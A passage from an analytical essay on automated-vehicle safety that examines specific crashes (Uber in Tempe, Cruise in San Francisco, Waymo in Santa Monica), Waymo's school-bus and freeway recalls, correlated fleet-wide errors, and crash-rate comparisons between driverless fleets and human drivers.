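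Uber had therefore accepted more failures to brake in exchange for fewer false alarms, and relied on the operator to intervene when the car failed to brake. It had also capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. By a rough calculation, the car was 22 metres from Herzberg when it detected the emergency. Braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 30 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

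The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its automated system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, then recreated the crash on a track with the same model of car. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

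This is direct evidence that one automated system added risk. An ordinary Volvo with an equally distracted driver would probably have been safer in this situation. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, kept Volvo's automatic braking on and removed the one-second wait. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### The operator and the attentive driver

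The operator had already completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB calls this a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less carefully because it rarely fails. It also faulted Uber, which had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier. The company seldom reviewed the video from the cameras facing the operators, although its reviews over about ten months had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

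The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking at any time in the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it before it reached Herzberg. Investigators who visited at the same hour found that the street lights lit her route well enough, although the road looks very dark in the dashboard video. A police officer approaching the site could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, though he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

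The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That seems right, though less certain than the police test suggests. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to research that the engineering consultancy Exponent used to analyze the San Francisco crash. That range overlaps with the time available in Tempe, so a slower driver might not have stopped. But that driver would probably have slowed the car, and Herzberg needed only half a second more.

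Arizona law required Herzberg to give way to the car, but she did not, and the NTSB thought drugs might have impaired her judgment. These facts matter for assigning blame, but much less for comparing drivers, because any driver on that road would have faced the same situation.

Macrae analysed 48 reports and other documents about the Tempe crash and argues that automation moves human fallibility elsewhere instead of removing it. The crash is a good example, because software designers, managers and the operator all made mistakes. The crash is weaker evidence about learned driving in general, because the car was a prototype and several of its worst faults were rules that people had written.

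### San Francisco, 2023

The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service in California happened on the night of 2 October 2023. An empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan driven by a person were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light changed, both set off towards the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, and a woman stepped into it against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). The Nissan's driver fled.

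Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other by Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined their timelines and drew harsher conclusions about the car.

The Cruise car had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. It correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane before it arrived, and accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing the lane. Koopman argues that this may have broken a California rule that requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The paths the car predicted for the woman and the Nissan showed, 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, that they might collide. This had no effect on its driving, because the software checked only whether other road users' paths conflicted with the car's.

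After the Nissan struck her, the self-driving car's system lost track of her two seconds before the car hit her, and recognised her only intermittently from then on. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, 6.6 metres ahead. Exponent calculated that a braking command at that moment would have narrowly avoided the collision. The car sent one about half a second later, when the system had registered only that something unidentified was in the road, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

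No driver could have predicted exactly where the Nissan would throw the pedestrian, so that part of the uncertainty was aleatoric. The danger was easier to foresee, because she was standing in a traffic lane with a car accelerating towards her. The software did not consider that two other road users might collide, which was an epistemic gap. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether a car could have tracked her through such an impact. Koopman replies that developers' intuitions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override systematic safety engineering.

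### Could a person have stopped?

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision. It allowed two to three seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds. The Cruise car hit the woman 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

That calculation underestimates human drivers, because 2.9 seconds is how long the Cruise car took to reach her while barely slowing down, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Exponent's speeds put the car about 23 metres from the point of contact when the Nissan struck her. At 17.6 mph, a driver who responded in two seconds would have travelled about 16 metres before braking and less than 5 more while braking, stopping about 3 metres short. The slowest response that would still have avoided contact is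 about 2.4 seconds, and a driver who took three seconds would have hit her at full speed.

An alert person who saw the first collision might have avoided the second. Exponent notes that some drivers would have braked on seeing it, while glare or a windscreen pillar might have kept others from noticing. Someone who responded only when the woman landed in the lane could not have avoided hitting her, since people take more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect. Averages for human drivers also include people like the Nissan's driver, who hit the woman while she was standing in plain view and did not brake until afterwards.

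### Misreading the impact

The car's behaviour after it stopped compares much less favourably with a human driver's. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second and then began to pull over with the woman underneath it.

The system's response depended on its estimate of where the impact had occurred. It used its last estimate of her position, which was wrong partly because the car's body blocked the lidar's view of anything so close, and incorrectly classified the crash as her hitting the side of the car. The software responded to that kind of side impact by moving the car out of traffic, whereas a correct classification would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and should not have needed to move, but because of a map error, the software determined that it did.

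A camera on the left side showed the woman's legs throughout. The system detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped about seven seconds after it began to move, because her body was resisting its motion and the wheels were turning at different speeds. The software treated this as a fault in the car. If it had not, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to Quinn Emanuel's report.

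The blind spot around the car made its estimate of the pedestrian's position unreliable, and more training could not have given the lidar a view of that area. The camera images did show her legs, so the failure to recognise them was epistemic. But the planner could have chosen safely without locating her, because the car had just hit something that its own rules required it to treat as a possible person. If driving over a person has a loss of 1,000 and blocking a lane for a while has a loss of 1, the car should stay where it is when the chance that someone is underneath is greater than one in 1,000.

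Exponent states that an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what. This is the clearest human advantage in any of these cases. It depends on the general understanding that Shwartz and Cummings say such systems lack, which tells a person that a pedestrian who disappears from view in front of the bumper may still be there.

Engineers could have prevented the dragging without giving the car that understanding. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already moving, and one of them later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for their help. He suspects that Cruise made its cars move out of the way partly because the public had criticised them for blocking streets.

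### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver assistance depends on cameras and a human supervisor, and low sun can blind both. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving in about 2.4 million Teslas, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. NHTSA set out to assess whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond to it appropriately.

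When glare or dust has removed all trace of a person from the image, the uncertainty about whether someone is there is aleatoric. But recognising that an image is washed out is much easier than finding a person in it. A system can learn to recognise washed-out images from ordinary recordings, then slow down or ask the driver to take over. A car that keeps its speed in such conditions has made an avoidable error, even if losing sight of the road was unavoidable. Adding radar would reduce the aleatoric uncertainty.

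A careful driver who can't see through the glare slows down, although the studies of night driving suggest that many people drive too fast for what they can see. When a Tesla's software controls the speed, the driver is still responsible for slowing down. A crash in these conditions can therefore show that the car and driver failed together, but not how the same person would have driven alone.

### Santa Monica, 2026

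At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It turned left and drove past a queue of five cars waiting in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue, walked to the front of it and hurried across the road through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

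This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which gives preliminary findings from school and vehicle video. An earlier summary in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. A queue of cars outside a school and a double-parked SUV both warn a driver that a child may step out, but the driver would need to look in different places.

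According to Waymo, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. The company's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked at 8 m/s², the car began braking about a quarter of a second before the modelled driver would have. That advantage is believable for a computer and greatly reduces the force of the impact. The NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the initial speed of 17 mph and the braking, but don't include an impact speed.

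By Waymo's account, perception worked very well, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the extra-risk argument. Until the girl appeared, the uncertainty about whether a child was behind the SUV was aleatoric for the car. But the system could have learned the general chance of a child stepping out there. The car had just stopped at the school during drop-off, and NHTSA notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

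NHTSA therefore opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution, including whether it obeyed posted speed limits. The limit was 25 mph where the car hit the girl, so 17 mph was legal there, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The preliminary findings do not give the car's speed in the school zone.

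Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that many people drive past schools faster than the robotaxi did, and that a higher speed would have made the collision much more severe. He is probably right that the girl was better off with this car than with a typical hurried driver, but a careful and competent driver might have been going slowly enough to miss her.

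When the NTSB published its findings on 3 March 2026, it had not yet determined a probable cause and said that every aspect of the crash remained under investigation. The girl came from the car's left, but the point of contact was near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. If the car had approached slightly more slowly, she might have had time to get clear.

### Five metres of warning

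An invented example separates the effect of a quick reaction from that of a lower speed. A child appears 5 metres ahead of a car that brakes at a constant 8 m/s². If the car is travelling at v metres per second and braking begins after a delay of t seconds, it needs a distance of

vt + v²/16

to stop. At 17 mph, or 7.6 m/s, a car that responds in 0.2 seconds travels 1.5 metres before braking and needs 3.6 more to stop. It runs out of room by about 13 cm and touches the child at 3 mph. A driver who takes 0.8 seconds would travel 6.1 metres in that time, so they hit the child at full speed before braking at all. The next table gives the contact speed for other combinations.

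| Speed when the child appears | 0.2 s delay | 0.5 s delay | 0.8 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph | 15 mph |
| 17 mph | 3 mph | 14 mph | 17 mph |
| 25 mph | 20 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph |

At 17 mph, a fast reaction reduces a serious blow to a touch. At 10 mph, reaction time doesn't change the outcome, because even the slowest driver stops 17 cm short of the pedestrian. At 25 mph, the legal limit where the Santa Monica crash happened, even a 0.2-second reaction doesn't help much.

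Waymo's 14 mph figure assumes a human driver who was already travelling at 17 mph when the girl appeared. The comparison is good evidence that the car reacted faster than an attentive person would, but NHTSA is asking how fast the car should have been travelling before she appeared.

This kind of caution would add nine seconds to the drive past the school, since 100 metres takes 22 seconds at 10 mph and 13 at 17 mph. That delay is small on one street during drop-off, but a car that crawled past every parked vehicle in a city would be nearly useless and might tempt other drivers to overtake dangerously. A planner therefore needs a good estimate of where children are likely to appear, and learning from data can help provide it.

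### From single crashes to rates

These investigations are good evidence of how automated cars fail. They show that a system can detect a person for five seconds without predicting her path, or lose track of her under its own bumper. Crash rates could not have revealed either failure. But the cases cannot show how often such failures happen, because investigators chose them for ending in a crash. They did not examine the occasions when an Uber test car mistook a pedestrian for a bicycle and she crossed safely.

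Selection also affects the comparison with human drivers. They kill thousands of pedestrians in the United States every year, and few of those deaths lead to a public account of what the driver saw and when. If they all did, these accounts would presumably describe many strange errors, such as looking straight at someone and not reacting.

The companies involved also supply much of the evidence. Uber and Volvo ran the simulations of what their systems could have done in Tempe, Cruise paid for both investigations of its own crash, and Waymo produced the 14 mph estimate. Cruise's reports to NHTSA are a good reason to treat such evidence with care. The first left out the dragging, as did the one filed on 11 October, nine days after the crash. Koopman recommends assuming that the published investigations present the company as favourably as the facts allow.

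Even a complete set of reports would not yield a rate without a count of the miles driven. Quinn Emanuel's report states that the San Francisco crash was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. By the standard calculation for rare events, one injury in five million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between one per 900,000 miles and one per 200 million miles, approximately. The highest of these rates is about 220 times the lowest.

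## Defects that repeat across a fleet

A crash investigation seldom establishes whether other cars in the fleet would have made the same mistake. Recall files are better evidence because a manufacturer has to state which vehicles share a defect. In its recalls over school buses and freeway roadworks, Waymo reported that 100% of the affected cars had the defect. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one flaw produces the same error in many vehicles. Learning theory gives reasons to expect such failures in cars that run copies of the same software, and American defect records from 2025 and 2026 contain several possible examples.

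### Waymo and the stopped school buses

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm while children get on or off, and on most undivided roads drivers in both directions must wait. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. NHTSA wrote to the company that the car passed close to children getting off, turned left across the front of the bus and drove past the stop arm on the other side of the bus. Waymo said the car could not see the lights or the stop sign from where it was, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, it reasoned that a fleet covering two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

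Other Waymo cars had also driven on while a school bus's stop arm was out, many of them in Austin, Texas. Waymo gave a cause in the recall report it filed on 10 December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Its cars already had a feature that stops them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road while the stop arm was still out.

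The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and sent a correction to all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations for it, though no car had hit anyone. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and that the company refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

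The violations continued, and Austin's school district had counted 19 by early December, at least five of them after 17 November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News, and Audacy reports another case on 25 March 2026.

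On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) explains that NHTSA did so because most of the incidents it had identified came after the company had finished the update. A query is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA also keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

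The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If NHTSA counted incidents up to the day it opened the query, its count covered about 36 school weeks after the fix. With the same number of cars on the road throughout, half the incidents would have come after the fix even if it had cut the weekly rate by three-quarters.

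Waymo told reporters in its defence that it had received no citations since March, which makes this charitable reading harder to accept. If the incidents did stop in March, most of them happened in the nine weeks before the fix and the roughly 15 school weeks after it, with more of them after it than before. The weekly rate would then have fallen by at most about 40% in those first months, and whatever ended the violations probably came later than the recall remedy.

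### Why the repair was incomplete

The recall report documents one cause, a conflict between waiting for a bus and getting out of its way. The remedy changed which of the two takes priority. But at least two known cases had different causes. In Atlanta, according to Waymo, the bus's signals were out of view. The other case, in Austin on 12 January 2026, is the best documented.

In one incident, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), it then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had stopped the car, flagged uncertainty and referred the question to a person, which is what most safety engineers would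 want from it.

The rest of the explanation is inference. Many errors can cause a car to pass a bus. The detector can fail to read the lights, the prediction can be wrong about the bus, the planner can rank two goals in the wrong order, or a remote employee can misread an image. Someone who learns the rule at driving school applies it to any bus they notice, but the car relies on several components to follow it, and correcting one leaves the faults in the others.

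Waymo also met with the school district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to its statement in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This suggests its engineers also suspected an epistemic gap in perception. NHTSA has opened a query but has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

It is also unclear how much machine learning contributed to the fault. The recall report attributes the fault to a change in the prediction method, but engineers may have written the rule about priority vehicles by hand. Still, the case fits a familiar weakness of learned components. A new version can predict most road users better than the old one but do worse with a rare one, such as a stationary bus with its lights flashing.

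### Closed freeways and unsafe lane changes

In Waymo's freeway recall, too, more incidents followed a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars that might drive into construction zones at speed, either because the software failed to recognise the zone or because it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard. In Phoenix, one car passed ramp closure signs and entered planned roadworks on 11 April 2026, and five did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, after those changes, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

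On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The department described "recurrent incursions" into construction zones that earlier measures had not stopped (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

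The Route 101 closure involved no injuries or collisions. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with three cars entering one closure on the same day. Still, nobody has published how many closures the fleet handled correctly, or whether the November cars had the same fault as those in May.

Uber's partner Avride, which has a much smaller fleet, had a defect that did cause crashes. The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, reports that NHTSA opened an investigation on 6 May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, mostly in Dallas and Austin. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or their paths, failed to slow for stopped or slow traffic, and hit stationary objects sticking out into the lane. One person had a minor injury. NHTSA suggested that the cars might be too assertive and not competent enough. Avride said that its incidents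 per mile had fallen steadily.

In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because the software might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. The company was to update all of them by the end of the month. The recall, as described, covers the lane changes more clearly than the failures to slow down. All 16 crashes happened with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, which fits the track experiments showing that people supervise automation poorly. But the monitors may also have prevented crashes that nobody counted. Calculating a crash rate would also require Avride's mileage.

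### No defect file for human drivers

Human drivers know the school-bus rule and often break it. On 12 January in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car, four of them before the Waymo did. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year.

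Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the national estimate of school-bus violations works out at roughly one per 76,000 miles. By January 2026, Austin had recorded 24 Waymo violations and Atlanta nine. At two million miles a week over the roughly 22 weeks since Austin's school year began, that is about one per 1.3 million miles. The comparison is heavily biased in Waymo's favor, because the human figure estimates every violation in the country, while Waymo's includes only those that two school districts recorded. Waymo may outperform people around buses, as it claims, but these figures don't prove it.

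No agency keeps a defect file on human drivers, which is the larger difficulty in comparing them with learned systems. If a thousand people misread the same confusing roadworks, no regulator opens a recall query. A learned system therefore has a worse defect record than people even where it drives better. Several entries in that record also describe no physical harm. Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus defect, and the worst outcome in the Avride file is one minor injury. Entries without injuries are still useful evidence of danger, since a car that passes a school bus's stop arm could have hit a child stepping out, but they cannot be added to a count of injuries.

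### Errors that arrive together

The dates in Waymo's freeway recall show how errors in copied software differ statistically from those of separate drivers. The 13 events it lists fell on three days, in groups of one, five and seven. If 13 independent errors had been scattered at random over those 38 days, the chance of seven or more landing on any single day would be about one in two million. The errors were plainly not independent, although this figure overstates the case a little because Waymo's safety committee met in response to clusters, so the report lists clusters. Part of the cause also lies outside the car, since a badly marked closure can mislead several human drivers too.

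Suppose each of *n* cars has a probability *p* of making a certain error on a given night, and the errors of any two cars have a correlation ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means that both cars always err together. The expected number of errors is *np* whatever the correlation, but the variance is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The table uses an invented error probability of 0.2%. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how much a typical night differs from the average.

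| Fleet size | Expected errors | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8 | 2.8 | 18 |
| 20,000 | 40 | 6.3 | 90 |

If cars make errors independently, the errors average out across the fleet. As the fleet grows from 4,000 cars to 20,000, the typical departure from the expected number of errors per night falls from 35% of that number to 16%. With a correlation of only 0.01 between cars' errors, the typical departure stays at more than twice the expected number however large the fleet becomes. Most nights then have fewer errors than average, and a few have very many.

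That matters most where the damage rises faster than the number of errors, as it did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of the city and put its traffic signals out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) gives the company's figure of 7,000 dark signals that its cars handled successfully. Many others got stuck. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counted more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, at least 63 of which somebody had to retrieve by hand. They delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. (City officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco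 leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, and one car could account for several.)

A single confirmation request is harmless, but many at once can leave cars standing in the road even if no car has made a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 remote employees each answer one request a minute. If 1,600 requests were spread evenly over a day, about one would arrive each minute and no car would wait. If 60 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are standing in the road, and the next one to ask will wait 20 minutes.

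Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble during the power cut did not look like a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as it began. If he is right, the incident is good evidence that a fleet can fail together through something its cars share other than a learned model, in this case a remote staff of limited size. It is poor evidence of a gap in the model itself. Outsiders cannot check how close other companies are to that staffing limit. In 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven operators how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to disclose it.

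### When stopping is the wrong response

When a self-driving car cannot safely continue, it enters what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping with its hazard lights on, at the side of the road if possible. This rule assumes that a stopped car can do little damage. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public incidents in which that assumption was wrong. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, another Austin robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance crew responding to a fatal shooting.

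These cases come from news reports, hearings and court papers, so we know that such stops happen but not how often. Making cars more reluctant to stop in general would not help, because the Cruise car in San Francisco should have stayed stopped after the impact, and one of Waymo's recalls concerns cars that slowed for deep floodwater on fast roads when they should have stopped.

Whether a car should stop depends on where it is as well as on how uncertain it is. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that hitting a person has a loss of 1,000 and blocking a lane a loss of 1. If moving on slowly has a one-in-500 chance of hitting someone, its expected loss is 2, so the car should stop. If there is also a 1% chance that an ambulance needs the lane, and delaying it has a loss of 200, the expected loss of stopping rises to 3, so the car should creep to the kerb. A planner that accounts only for its own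 collisions would stop in both cases.

Tandon and colleagues want cars to recognise the gestures and spoken instructions of police and firefighters, which would have helped at several of these scenes. They also want cars to make more use of remote guidance, but that looks less promising after the power cut, when remote guidance was the bottleneck, and after the wrong answer from Novi.

### One correction for every car

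Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once, as in Waymo's flooding recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the danger as losing control of the car in water too deep to cross. Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026, before the company filed its recall report. Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026) gives the number of affected cars as 3,791.

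Waymo had narrowed the cars' operating domain so that they would meet less water, but the cars had not learned to judge it any better. The permanent remedy was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. Waymo corrected an older fault, in which cars hit gates and chains across the road without injuring anyone, in the software itself. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* lists only software from before a release of 7 November 2024 as defective, so by Waymo's account one release fixed the fault across the fleet.

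Narrowing the domain is fast because engineers do not need to find the cause first. Correcting behaviour takes longer and can go wrong. In the school-bus case, one fleet-wide release introduced the fault, and the next did not end the violations. A company must decide whether to keep its cars on the road while it works on a fix. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use when it has proof that its software is breaking a traffic law, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead of withdrawing them. Waymo kept its Austin service running during school hours. A year later, after the freeway closures, it stopped driverless freeway trips in all five of its freeway markets, including three outside California that the state's order did not cover.

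## Crash rates of driverless fleets and human drivers

Human drivers and driverless cars can be compared by their crashes per mile driven if "crash" means the same thing for both, but for years it did not. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, the federal rule on reporting crashes of automated vehicles, companies had to report almost any physical contact until June 2025. Human drivers report a crash to the police if it seems serious enough, and often they don't report even those crashes.

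### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published by IIHS in July 2026, is the most careful independent attempt to correct for this difference. It uses the reports that companies filed on crashes between July 2021 and December 2024, and excludes those unsuitable for comparison with human drivers.

| What remained after each step | Number |
|---|---|
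| Reports from all companies | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo | 89 |
| Those involving a Waymo with no human driver | 64 |

Narrowing the count from 736 to 159 depended on judgement. The researchers read each written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. An airbag deployment always counted. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the crash usually did not count. Two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. They counted every "maybe" as a yes.

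Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities and years had 4.06 per million, over 222 billion miles. Both figures exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its cars had 14 crashes with injuries, 81% fewer per mile than human drivers (68% to 89%).

The result depends heavily on the filtering. Without the judgement about the police, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, 1.8 times the human rate. Counting only the 25 clear cases, their crash rate was 88% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they left out (45%).

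That is hard to believe, although the researchers' judgement did not always match whether the police were involved. Across all companies, police were involved in 16% of the crashes the researchers dismissed and 68% of those they were sure about. The categories add up to about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its advantage would shrink from 68% to about 64%.

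### The spread between cities

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |

The Austin figure is very weak evidence, because one crash fewer would have made Waymo's rate there 48% lower than the human rate, and one more would have made it 55% higher.

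San Francisco's 25 crashes are enough to suggest a real difference from Phoenix. Waymo's rate was only moderately higher in San Francisco, but the human rate was about half that of Phoenix. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that this may reflect inconsistent police reporting, and the injury figures support that explanation. Injuries occurred in 29% of human drivers' reported crashes in Phoenix and 53% in the San Francisco area, as would happen if police there recorded fewer minor crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 76% lower in San Francisco and 77% lower in Los Angeles. The difference between cities almost disappears for these crashes, though San Francisco's figure comes from only five Waymo crashes.

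### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a longer record, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports about 182 crashes with any injury, 82% fewer than the approximately 1,023 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death.

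The human figure is an estimate. Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven, for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the counties where it operates. It then allows for injury crashes that nobody reported. NHTSA estimates these at 32% of the total, so 68 reported crashes stand for 100 real ones. Finally, Waymo weights each part of a city by its own mileage there:

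benchmark = Σₐ wₐhₐ

where wₐ is the share of Waymo's miles in area a, and hₐ is the human crash rate in that area. Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi does 70% of its driving downtown, its fair benchmark is 4.8. A robotaxi that crashed once per million miles would then be 79% better than people, instead of 64%.

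Comparing Waymo's human benchmark with IIHS's human crash rates shows how much these adjustments matter. After correction for unreported crashes, IIHS's injury-crash rates are 1.96 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, close to Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. In San Francisco, IIHS's corrected rate is 1.87, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The likely reason is that IIHS's area includes Oakland and the surrounding suburbs, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive.

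San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, so an error in the city's benchmark would affect the total. Leaving the city out lowers the overall reduction from 82% to about 73%. Keeping it in but dropping the correction for unreported crashes gives about 74%. Reasonable researchers could make these choices differently, which would change the size of Waymo's advantage but not its direction.

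### Seven pedestrians

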